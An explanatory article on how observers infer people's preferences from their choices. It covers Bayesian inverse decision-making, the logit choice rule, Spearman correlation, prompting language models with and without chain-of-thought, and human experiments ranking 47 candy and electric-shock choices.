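# Inferring people's preferences from their choices: language models compared with human judges, and the effect of chain-of-thought prompting

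## Background: what it means to infer a preference from a choice

Preference inference is working out what someone likes or dislikes from their observed choices. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing. Psychologists have studied it in adults and children. More recently, researchers have given the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether they reach the same conclusions as people.

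*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) introduces the problem with a lunch order. Alice can have one of three boxes: an eggplant sandwich with a cookie, a turkey sandwich with a slice of cake, or a tuna sandwich with an apple. She takes the eggplant sandwich and the cookie. The question is how much she likes eggplant sandwiches. Hers was the only box with eggplant, which suggests that she likes them a good deal. But it was also the only box with a cookie, and perhaps she would have put up with any sandwich to get it. She may also be unable to stand turkey or tuna, or she may have been in a hurry and pointed at the nearest box.

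It helps to put numbers on this. Utility is a number for how much a person values an item: a higher number means that the person wants it more, and a negative number means that they would rather not have it. (Jern and colleagues use candies as the typical case of positive utility and electric shocks as the typical case of negative utility.) Suppose, as they do, that a box is worth the sum of the things in it. Then three quite different Alices, with utilities made up here for illustration, all walk away with the same lunch:

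| Alice's tastes | Eggplant + cookie | Turkey + cake | Tuna + apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves eggplant | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Loves cookies, mildly dislikes eggplant | −1 + 6 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Dislikes turkey and tuna | 1 + 1 = 2 | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

An observer who sees only the order can't tell which of these Alices placed it, and the utility of eggplant ranges from 5 down to −1 among them. The other options on the menu help narrow this down. If every box contains a cookie, Alice would have got one whatever she ordered, so her choice is stronger evidence that she likes eggplant. If every box contains eggplant instead, the order suggests she wanted the cookie. Background knowledge matters too, because more people like cookies than eggplant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, can be used to weigh all of these explanations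 at once.

So some choices suggest a preference more strongly than others, and experimenters mostly ask observers to compare them, for example by judging which of two choices more strongly suggests that a person likes eggplant. In Jern and colleagues' 47-choice ranking task, observers order the choices by how strongly each suggests that the person likes an item called X.

Preference inference is one small part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them in reasoning. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. People find it hard not to attribute mental states. Alan Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* begins with an animation from a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel in which simple shapes move around, and most viewers see a drama with characters who want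 things. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites studies on both sides and treats inferring a preference from a choice as a specific form of this ability that can be measured quantitatively. This form is narrow because it doesn't require reasoning about mistaken beliefs. Alice knows what is in the boxes, and an observer could do well on lunch orders but still fail at stories in which someone is wrong about where something is.

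Inferring preferences from choices matters in practice because some assistants must learn what a user wants from what the user does. If a user chooses a 6 a.m. flight because it is the cheapest, and the assistant infers that the user loves early mornings, it will keep booking early flights. Liu and colleagues argue that a system needs to be able to interpret behaviour before it can find effective ways to help people or learn what they value.

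### Inferring, predicting and choosing

Researchers can ask what a language model infers about someone else's preferences, what it predicts that person will choose, or what it would choose itself. These questions sound alike but require different experiments.

Jern's chapter uses an example about fruit to distinguish choice prediction from preference inference. Rue likes peaches more than oranges, and oranges more than apples. In choice prediction, an observer who knows this predicts that Rue will probably take the peach if offered one of each. In preference inference, an observer who knows nothing about her tastes sees her take the peach and guesses that she likes peaches best. Cognitive scientists call these forward modelling and inverse modelling, respectively. Both depend on the assumption that people's tastes guide their choices in a reasonably orderly way.

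Predicting a choice and making one are easier to confuse, because the two questions can be worded almost identically. Liu and colleagues gave models descriptions of two gambling machines, each with its possible payoffs and their probabilities. For example, one machine might pay $5 for certain, while the other offers an even chance of $10 or nothing. They ended the prompt with "Which machine does the person choose?" to get a prediction, and with "Which machine do you choose?" to get the model's own choice. A person can answer these differently. Someone who would always take the certain $5 may know that a friend would gamble, just as someone who hates eggplant can work out that Alice loves it. With a language model, it isn't obvious what the question about its own choice measures, because the model receives no money and Liu and colleagues used that question to have the model stand in for a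 human participant.

The comparison between language models and human judges concerns how they infer preferences from choices. Predictions of people's choices are also useful evidence, because inferring a preference from a choice requires some idea of how people choose, and predictions help reveal that idea. A model's own choices are weaker evidence, because they may reflect either that same idea or something else, such as training to give the mathematically best answer.

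Researchers also score inferences differently from predictions. They can check a prediction about gambles against what people actually chose. In the candy experiments, the chooser is hypothetical, so candy X has no true utility to check against. Researchers instead compare a language model's answers with those of human observers and of a mathematical model of how an ideal observer would reason.

### Putting the question to a language model

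A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and users steer it with a prompt, which is the text the model continues or answers. Liu and colleagues gave their models each inference problem in two versions of a prompt that differ only at the end.

One of their example prompts runs as follows. Two people have each chosen between bags of candy, and each candy is a different colour. In Choice 1 there was a bag with a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue candy, and another bag with nothing but a black one; the person took the single black candy. In Choice 2 there was only one bag, with yellow, black, red and brown in it, and the person took that. A reminder follows that nobody could reject all of the bags, so that a person facing a single bag had no real choice. The model then has to say which choice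 "more strongly suggests that the person making the choice likes black candies". (Intuitively it is Choice 1, where someone gave up four candies for a black one.)

In the zero-shot form, the prompt includes instructions to respond with one of two labels and ends with "Do not include anything else in your answer." The chain-of-thought form replaces those instructions with "Let's think step by step," and the model writes out some reasoning before it chooses. Because the answer is then inside a paragraph, Liu and colleagues extracted it with handwritten rules, and where the rules failed they asked the model to classify its own response.

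The terms have changed meaning a little since researchers introduced them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed sample questions, typically eight, before the real one, with answers that spelled out the intermediate steps: Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence about thinking step by step, then fed the resulting text back to the model with a cue for the final answer. In that paper, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples. Both prompts in the candy experiment are zero-shot in this sense, and the longer one is strictly "zero-shot chain-of-thought". Studies of preference inference use "zero-shot" more narrowly, for prompts that contain no examples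 and ask for the answer without written reasoning.

Writing down intermediate steps can affect a language model's answer because the model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it. If the model must begin with the answer, it can't write out intermediate results first. If it first writes that one person gave up four candies and that the other had no alternative, those facts become part of the text on which it bases its answer. Wei and colleagues note that a chain of thought also lets the model use more computation on problems that need more steps. They also value the chain of thought for suggesting how the model may have reached its answer. But they add that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remains an open question, so the written steps should be read as a clue to those computations rather than a record of them.

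Liu and colleagues ran their inference experiments in April and May 2024 on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. With models of that generation, a line in the prompt was enough to turn written reasoning on or off. The strongest models since then are mostly reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, without being asked to. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the large gains from such models to the end of 2024 and after. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the model when its answer passes the check.

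OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, says in its guide for programmers that a reasoning model breaks the prompt down and considers several approaches before it responds, and that it may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), which the programmer can't read. Because the model already does this, asking it to think step by step is redundant, and OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older o-series, advises against it.

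That makes the 2024 contrast hard to repeat on the newest systems. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the Claude models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 also reject requests to turn reasoning off, although they may skip it on simple questions. Prompting doesn't reliably prevent reasoning either. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that the phrase "Answer directly without deliberating." did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning first at medium effort and above. An experimenter can still run an answer-only condition on some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which accepts the off setting at all but the highest effort levels. With the others, a prompt that asks for only a label limits the visible output, but the model may still reason for an unknown amount before answering. The experimenter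 also can't read the reasoning itself, since Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

After a model and a group of people have each ranked the same choices, researchers usually use the Spearman correlation to measure how similar the two rankings are. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

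Take four choices. One judge ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and another ranks the same choices 1, 3, 2, 4, so that the two judges disagree only about the middle pair. To get the correlation, subtract one judge's rank from the other's for each choice, square the differences and add them up. Here the differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and the squares add up to 2. With *n* choices and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

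which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Had the second judge ranked the choices 4, 3, 2, 1, the squares would have added up to 20, and the result would have been 1 − 120/60 = −1. (When two choices tie, they share the average of the ranks they would have taken up, and one correlates those ranks directly instead of using the short formula.)

The same correlation means something different in a longer list. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.2 in a list of four, but by only about 0.0001 in a list of 47. If two rankings of 47 choices have a correlation of 0.8, a typical choice sits eight or nine places apart in the two lists (measured by the root mean square difference). At 0.95, it sits about four places apart. A high correlation can therefore leave room for a fair number of small disagreements or a few large ones, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. The correlation also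 depends only on order. Two judges who both rank Choice 1 above Choice 2 as evidence of a liking for black candies count as agreeing perfectly on that pair, even if one finds Choice 1 overwhelming evidence and the other finds it barely better than Choice 2.

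## Theory: how a choice can reveal a preference

Jern and colleagues use an inverse decision-making model to work out how an ideal observer would order the choices. They start with an assumption about how preferences produce choices, then use Bayes' rule to infer the preferences behind a choice.

### From preferences to choices

The model assumes that utilities add up, as they did in Alice's lunch boxes. It also assumes the logit choice rule, under which people choose options with higher total utility more often, but not always. If there are *n* options with total utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the probability that someone chooses option *j* is

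P(choose *j*) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)],

where exp(U) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power U. The exponentials are there partly because they are always positive. If you just divided each option's utility by the total, then of two electric shocks worth −1 and −2 the worse one would get a probability of 2/3. The logit rule gives it 0.27.

Under this rule, the Alice who loves eggplant (boxes worth 6, 3 and 3) orders the box with eggplant and a cookie with probability 0.91. The Alice who mainly wants the cookie (5, 3 and 3) orders that box with probability 0.79, and the Alice who hates turkey and tuna (2, −1 and −2) orders it with probability 0.94.

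The logit rule assigns probabilities to Alice's lunch order, but she need not be choosing at random. The probabilities may describe what the observer doesn't know. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which applies the same kind of model to young children's inferences, justifies the rule this way. People choose the option they value most, but part of each option's value comes from features only they know about, such as whether Alice had turkey yesterday. If these hidden contributions are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the logit rule follows exactly. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) works through the derivation.

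### From the choice back to the preferences

Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice).

The bar means "given". The prior, P(utilities), is how likely the observer thought each set of tastes was before seeing the choice. The likelihood, P(choice | utilities), comes from the logit rule. The marginal likelihood, P(choice), is the probability of the choice averaged over all the tastes the chooser might have had, weighted by how likely each set of tastes was under the prior. The posterior, on the left, is what the observer should believe after seeing the choice.

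Suppose the observer thinks that the three Alices are the only possibilities and are equally likely. After the observer sees the order, the probabilities are still close to a third each, at 0.35 for the eggplant lover, 0.30 for the cookie lover and 0.36 for the Alice who dislikes turkey and tuna. All three would probably have ordered this lunch, so the order barely helps the observer tell them apart. If cookie lovers are three times as common as each of the others, the cookie lover becomes the most probable at 0.56, even though she is the least likely of the three to order this lunch.

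*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) describes the same difficulty in games where one person picks between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Someone might pick a given option out of generosity, guilt, indifference or a wish to come out ahead. The paper's model addresses this by using a series of choices, and the posterior after each choice becomes the prior for the next.

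### A worked example

Jern and colleagues illustrate the calculation with choice 38 of their 47, in which someone chooses a bag containing only candy X over a bag containing only A and a bag containing only B. To keep the arithmetic short, they assume each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Before the choice, the expected utility of X is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.40.

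Three candies with two possible utilities each make eight possible sets of tastes:

| A | B | X | Prior | Probability of taking X | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.0720 | 0.2160 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.0830 | 0.2489 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0305 | 0.0916 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.0405 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0305 | 0.0916 |
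| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.0405 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.0149 | 0.0447 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.0213 | 0.0640 |

In the second row, X is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. The prior for this row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Under the logit rule, the chance that a person with these preferences takes X is e² / (e + e + e²) = 0.576, and multiplying the two gives 0.0830. The products in that column must add up to 1/3, the marginal likelihood, because the observer starts with the same beliefs about all three candies. Dividing each product by 1/3 gives the posterior.

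After this one choice among three bags, the four rows in which X is worth 1 have a combined probability of 0.4439, down from 0.6, so the probability that X is worth 2 has risen from 0.4 to 0.5561. The expected utility of X has risen from 1.40 to 0.4439 × 1 + 0.5561 × 2, or about 1.56.

For the 47-choice ranking task, Jern and colleagues let utilities be any number and gave each candy's utility a normal prior with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. They couldn't list every possible set of utilities, so they drew 20 million at random and weighted each one by how probable it made the choice. When someone takes a single X over a bag holding A, B, C and D (choice 47), the expected utility of X rises from 4.00 to 5.73. When someone takes X, A, B and C over a single D (choice 14), it stays at 4.00 to two decimal places, since nearly anyone would take four candies over one.

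### Four criteria for ordering the choices

Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible set of tastes, but the task asks for an order, so the model also needs a criterion for ranking. Jern and colleagues compare four:

- The absolute utility criterion orders choices by the average utility of X that the observer infers from each.
- The relative utility criterion orders them by the inferred probability that X is the item the chooser values most, counting ties.
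- The likelihood criterion orders them by how probable each choice would be if X were the item the chooser values most.
- The marginal likelihood criterion orders them by how improbable each choice was before anything was known of the chooser's preferences, which is 1 divided by P(choice).

Likelihood and marginal likelihood are each only one part of Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues included them to test whether an observer needs both parts, and people's rankings do turn out to follow the absolute and relative criteria much more closely. With the toy utilities of 1 and 2, the criteria give these values for four of the choices:

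| Choice | Absolute utility | Relative utility | Likelihood | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11: {X, A} over {X, B} | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 16: {X, A} over {B} | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| 34: {X} over {A} | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 38: {X} over {A} and {B} | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

The absolute and relative columns rank the choices in the same sensible order. Choice 11 comes last because both bags contain X, so the chooser would get X either way. Its values of 1.40 and 0.62 are what the observer believed before seeing the choice.

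The likelihood column wrongly ranks choice 34 above choice 38. Someone who passed up both A and B for X has given better evidence of liking X than someone who passed up only A. But a person whose favourite is X is less likely to take it from three bags (0.42) than from two (0.59), because more bags give hidden factors more chances to change the choice. The likelihood criterion ignores the fact that people in general are also less likely to take X from three bags, with the overall probability falling from 1/2 to 1/3. Dividing each likelihood by the overall probability, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 1.18 for choice 34 and 1.25 for choice 38, which is the correct order. The same fault is clearer in a forced choice. Someone offered only one bag takes it with probability 1, so the likelihood criterion ranks that choice highest even though it gives no evidence of preference.

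The marginal likelihood criterion goes wrong because it measures how surprising the whole choice is, regardless of how the choice relates to X. Choice 11 carries no information about X, yet it ties with choice 34 at 2.00. Choice 7, which is picking one of four bags that all contain X, scores 4.00 and ranks above choice 38.

### Where the absolute and relative criteria disagree

The absolute and relative criteria nearly always give the same order for candies, but they can differ for electric shocks. With shocks, the question is how well the chooser tolerates shock X, so every utility is negative and the best ones are closest to zero.

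In choice 16 the person accepts two shocks, X and A, when they could have had just B. Hardly anyone would do that unless both X and A were quite mild for them. In choice 38 the person chooses X alone over A alone or B alone. This suggests that X is the least bad of the three, but all of them could still be horrible. So choice 38 is better evidence than choice 16 that X is more tolerable than A or B, but weaker evidence that X is tolerable in itself.

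Jern and colleagues check this with utilities of −1 and −2 (prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4). The inferred average utility of X is −1.24 after choice 16 and −1.25 after choice 38, so choice 16 ranks slightly higher on the absolute criterion. The probability that X is the most tolerable shock is 0.79 after choice 16 and 0.81 after choice 38, so choice 38 ranks higher on the relative criterion. These gaps are tiny, but they grow with the normal prior, now centred on −4. Accepting four shocks instead of one (choice 14) gives X an average utility of −2.27, while picking X from five single shocks (choice 42) gives −2.84. The probability that X is the most tolerable is 0.25 after choice 14 and 0.55 after choice 42. Both criteria are reasonable here, since "finds X tolerable" can mean either thing.

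### The feature-based account

Social psychologists explained these inferences differently decades earlier. According to the feature-based account, observers use surface cues, such as the number of items given up, without a model of how people choose. An influential version, Jones and Davis's correspondent inference theory of 1965, includes the principle that a chosen item is especially informative when it is unshared, meaning that no other option contains it. In 1974 Newtson divided this principle into two cues. An observer has stronger evidence that the person wanted a particular unshared item when the chosen option contains fewer such items, and also when the rejected options contain more unshared items of their own.

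Both cues follow from the logit rule and Bayes' rule, but the account has no complete list of cues and no way to generate one. In *Decision factors that support preference learning*, Jern and Kemp added the distribution of rejected items among the bags, a cue that, to their knowledge, nobody had identified. Someone who takes X over a single bag of A, B and C could have had all three candies, but if A, B and C are in separate bags, they could have had only one. The full model gives X an average utility of 5.52 with the single bag and 5.05 with separate bags. Jern and Kemp also point out that the cues about chosen items, rejected items and their distribution all reverse when shocks replace the candies. A cue-based theory has to add these reversals separately, while the inverse decision-making model only needs negative utilities to produce them.

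The account also has no rule for cases where cues conflict, one of which Newtson tested. In Jern and colleagues' version, Lee takes a bag with X and A over a bag with B and C and a bag with D and E, while Rachel takes a bag with only X over a bag with only C and a bag with only E. Lee gave up more items, which suggests that Lee has the stronger preference for X, but Rachel's bag contains only X, which suggests that Rachel does. Newtson found that people tend to choose Rachel, but he couldn't explain why. According to Jern and Kemp, he and others held that there was no logical reason for chosen items to matter more than rejected ones.

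Lee and Rachel each had three bags of equal size, so each choice had an overall probability of 1/3, and only the likelihoods differ. If both value X as highly as possible, neither of Rachel's other bags can be worth more than the one she chose, but one of Lee's can, for instance when A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 2 each. By Bayes' rule, Rachel's choice is therefore slightly stronger evidence of liking X. With the toy priors, the probability that X is worth 2 is 0.556 for Rachel and 0.545 for Lee. The difference is very small, so it is not surprising that intuition alone didn't settle the matter.

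Both accounts could still be right. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp) allows that the Bayesian model might describe the problem an observer has to solve, while cues describe how the mind solves it. An observer with enough well-chosen cues could produce nearly the same ranking as the model without thinking about how people choose.

### Choosers who always maximise utility

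Jern and colleagues also define a variant in which choosers always pick the option with the highest total utility. The rest of the model is unchanged.

The two versions differ in what an observer learns when someone repeats a choice. If a person who always maximises utility takes X over A three times, the observer learns nothing after the first choice, because such a person would choose the same way each time. Under the logit rule, the first choice might have been a fluke, and each repetition makes that less likely. In the toy example, the expected utility of X rises from 1.51 after one such choice to 1.70 after three.

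But for the 47 choices, the two versions make very similar predictions, so a ranking of those choices can't show which kind of chooser the observer has in mind. Jern and colleagues had to design separate comparisons to find out. Observers may also assume different kinds of chooser in different situations. Jern and colleagues note that few people would expect someone to pick at random between $10 and $20.

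### Assumptions that can fail

Equal priors are reasonable for unnamed coloured candies but not for eggplant and cookies, as the example of the three Alices showed. Real observers may also base their priors on their own tastes. Jern and colleagues cite a study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgments of what other voters thought of those candidates.

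Additive utilities fail when items affect each other's value. A Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player are worth little separately, and ice cream with tomatoes is worse than either alone. If A and B go well together, a person may choose a bag containing X, A and B because of that pair, so an observer should infer less about X than an additive model implies.

The logit rule has its own problem, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options there are. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, so each has a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. One would expect the car to stay at 1/2 and each bus to get 1/4. But the logit rule keeps the car and the blue bus equally likely, and it has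 to treat the two buses alike, so it gives all three a probability of 1/3.

An observer who uses this rule to infer preferences from choices makes a corresponding error. If the commuter drives, the observer infers a stronger liking for driving when there were two identical buses than when there was one. Likewise, the step from 1.51 to 1.56 between choices 34 and 38 makes sense if A and B are different candies, but not if B is A in another wrapper. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a probit model in which the hidden factors can be correlated, so that whatever puts a commuter off one bus can also put them off the other.

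The observer must also know what the options were. Lucas and colleagues modelled an experiment in which a puppet took five red discs from a box that contained nothing else. Under the basic model, this gives no evidence of the puppet's tastes, but children tended to treat it as a sign that the puppet liked the discs (although the effect could have been chance). The model fitted the children's answers better once Lucas and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the puppet could have done something else. This is presumably why it matters to tell observers that a chooser couldn't reject every bag.

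Finally, the formula fixes how consistently people follow their preferences. Stanley and colleagues make this adjustable by dividing every utility by a number called the temperature. When two options' utilities differ by 1, someone picks the better one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 55% of the time at a temperature of 5. But Betancourt shows that doubling all the utilities and the temperature together leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether someone has strong preferences and follows them loosely or has weak ones and follows them closely. A similar problem arises in more detailed models of the chooser. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision habits together, and gives the example of a player who contributes little in a game. The player may care little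 about the other players, plan only a short way ahead or discount future benefits, and the more of the behaviour one of these explains, the less is left for the other two to explain.

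## Experiments on people: how human observers rank choices

Lucas and colleagues had compared almost the same model with children's inferences about 11 choices. Jern and colleagues gave it a harder test by having adults rank 47 choices. In two smaller experiments, they then asked adults to compare one chooser with another.

### The 47-choice ranking task

The participants in the first experiment were 85 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Jern and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of them to rank choices between bags of candy and 42 to rank choices between sets of electric shocks, with each shock going to a different part of the body. The imaginary choosers in the shock version were taking part in an experiment and had to pick which set of shocks to receive.

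Each choice involves up to five items (X, A, B, C and D) spread over up to five options. The 47 are all the structurally different choices that satisfy these rules:

- The chosen option always contains X, since the question is about X.
- No two options are identical, and no option contains the same item twice. This keeps the number of choices finite.
- Only items in the chosen option can also appear in other options. This leaves out cases such as X over two separate bags of A, which is much like X over one.
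- If an item appears in more than one option, all the options contain the same number of items. This leaves out cases such as {X, A} over {A}, where one bag is simply better.

According to Jern and colleagues' first report of the data, each participant got a set of cards. Each card showed one choice as columns of coloured boxes, with the chosen column marked. Participants sorted the cards freely on a table, then wrote down their order from weakest to strongest evidence. The candy group judged the evidence that the person liked X, and the shock group judged the evidence that the person found shock X relatively tolerable. Participants in both groups could give several cards the same rank if the evidence seemed equal.

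Jern and colleagues excluded two people from the candy version and three from the shock version because each had placed at least five choices three or more standard deviations from the mean. This left 41 people in the candy version and 39 in the shock version. The table shows how they ranked some of the choices, from 1 (weakest evidence) to 47 (strongest). The choices are numbered according to their mean order in the candy version.

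| Choice | Candies: mean rank (SD) | Shocks: mean rank (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 5: {X}, with no other option | 6.3 (6.7) | 7.6 (11.3) |
| 11: {X, A} over {X, B} | 11.3 (5.6) | 12.2 (8.1) |
| 14: {X, A, B, C} over {D} | 12.6 (4.6) | 28.5 (14.4) |
| 34: {X} over {A} | 30.5 (9.1) | 29.9 (11.1) |
| 38: {X} over {A} and {B} | 37.7 (4.6) | 38.0 (7.4) |
| 42: {X} over {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} | 42.3 (3.4) | 43.1 (7.0) |
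| 47: {X} over {A, B, C, D} | 44.4 (5.3) | 23.5 (13.0) |

### How well the model fits

Jern and colleagues compared people's mean ranking with the ranking that each of the four criteria produces. These are the Spearman correlations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Criterion | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute utility | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.94) |
| Relative utility | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.96) |
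| Likelihood | −0.51 (−0.70 to −0.26) | −0.28 (−0.52 to 0.01) |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.85) | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.75) |

For candies, the absolute and relative criteria do equally well, and their ranks differ from people's mean ranks by only 2.3 places on average. Jern and colleagues didn't fit any part of the model to the rankings, so this agreement is more impressive than it would be from a fitted model.

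The likelihood criterion does so badly because it gets the extremes backwards. Even someone whose favourite candy is X would almost never give up four other candies for it, so the criterion ranks choice 47, where someone does this, last. People ranked it first. The marginal likelihood criterion gets choice 47 right, but it doesn't distinguish choice 7, where all four bags contain X, from choice 40, where someone takes a lone X over three other single candies. People put choice 7 at 10.5 and choice 40 at 40.6.

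The exact form of the choice rule matters much less. With a probit rule instead of the logit rule, the absolute criterion has correlations of 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tried a linear rule, under which an option's probability is its share of the total utility. The correlations were then 0.96 for candies but only 0.71 for shocks. The linear rule has to be modified to handle negative utilities, and with three or more options the modified probabilities add up to more than 1. Changing the mean and spread of the prior also made little difference. So the candy rankings support the idea that people infer preferences using some sensible model of choice, but they don't show that the model uses the logit rule in particular.

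### Where people and the model differ on candies

The absolute criterion clearly disagrees with people's rankings only on choices 1 to 13. Choices 1 to 5 have only one bag, and in choices 6 to 13 every bag contains X. None of these choices is evidence about X, so the criterion ties all 13 at rank 7. People gave the single-bag choices a mean rank of about 5 and the other eight a mean rank of about 11. Jern and colleagues suggest that people put the single-bag cards in a separate pile because a single bag makes it obvious that no choice took place. The disagreement is fairly harmless, because it only concerns the order of choices that provide no evidence about X, and people still ranked all 13 below the other 34.

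The relative criterion also has a small misfit, ranking choice 12, {X, A, B} over {X, A, C} and {X, B, D}, higher than people did. That choice gives information about the other candies, which slightly changes the probability that X is the favourite.

The full results also show a smaller pattern that Jern and colleagues don't discuss. Under the logit rule, an item in every bag cancels out, so choosing {X, A, B, C} over {D, A, B, C} is exactly as informative as choosing {X} over {A}. People gave the first choice a mean rank of 26.1 and the second 30.5. The versions with one or two shared candies fell in between, at 28.5 and 28.6. People may have thought that someone choosing between two full bags was considering more than X, or the extra candies may just have made the comparison harder to see.

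### Why the shock rankings are messier

People agreed with each other less about shocks than about candies. An individual's ranking correlated with the group's mean ranking at 0.90 on average for candies and 0.76 for shocks. This difference matters when a language model is scored against the same mean.

People disagreed most about choice 14, where someone accepts four shocks, including X, when they could have had just one. Of the 47 choices, this is the strongest evidence that the person tolerates X under the absolute criterion, but it ranks only 19th from the bottom under the relative criterion. The mean rank of 28.5 falls between the two and may describe few of the participants.

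To see whether people had used different criteria, Jern and colleagues grouped participants with similar rankings. In the candy version, 32 of the 41 people fell into a single group. In the shock version there were three main groups:

| Group | Absolute utility | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 13 people | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 6 people | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The other ten people didn't fit into any sizeable group. In total, 23 of the 39 people belonged to a group whose mean ranking closely followed one criterion or the other. These numbers depend on the cut-off for how similar two rankings must be to count as one group, and Jern and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the most informative grouping of the shock data. The grouping therefore explains the spread after the fact and doesn't test a prediction.

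Some of the disagreement comes from something other than the two criteria. Taking one shock instead of four (choice 47) reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would do it, and both criteria rank it with the forced choices. Yet people gave it a mean rank of 23.5, with a standard deviation of 13.0. Some of them may have applied a rule that works for candies, where giving up more means wanting X more. A regression on the model's errors fits this explanation. People ranked choices higher than the model did when the chooser had turned down more shocks, and lower when the chooser had accepted more.

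### Testing the feature-based account

Could people have produced these rankings from surface cues, without thinking about how others choose? To test this, Jern and colleagues put together ten cues. Two were Newtson's counts of items chosen and items given up, and the other eight came from brainstorming. Three more are also counts: the number of options given up, the number of those that contain X, and the size of the largest rejected option. The remaining five are yes-or-no questions:

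- Is X in every option?
- Is the chosen option the only one with X?
- Is X the only difference between the options?
- Are all the options the same size?
- Did the person take the largest option?

(For shocks, "smallest" replaces "largest".) A linear regression then gave each cue a weight and added them up to predict the mean ranking.

When Jern and colleagues fitted the regression to all 47 candy choices, it couldn't beat the inverse decision-making model even with all ten cues. For shocks, two cues were enough. But the regression had the advantage of learning from the very rankings it was trying to match. For a fairer test, they split the choices at random into 37 for fitting the weights, 5 for deciding which cues to keep and 5 for testing, and did this 500 times. They also ran a version with lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to drop weak cues. These are the average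 correlations on the five test choices:

| | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse decision-making model | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Cues, ordinary regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Cues, lasso regression | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The ordinary regression probably understates how well the cues work, because five choices are very few for picking the best of the 1,023 possible subsets of ten cues. The lasso version used those five choices to set only one number, and it did better. It still falls well short of the inverse decision-making model for candies, but for shocks the gap is only 0.02, which is negligible when each test contains five choices and swapping two adjacent choices in the ranking lowers the score by 0.1.

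Jern and colleagues also fitted the regression to each person separately. In the candy version, the regression needed at least four cues to match the model for most people, and for 13 of the 41 it didn't fit better than the model even with ten cues. In the shock version, a regression with a single cue fitted 21 of the 39 people better than the model did.

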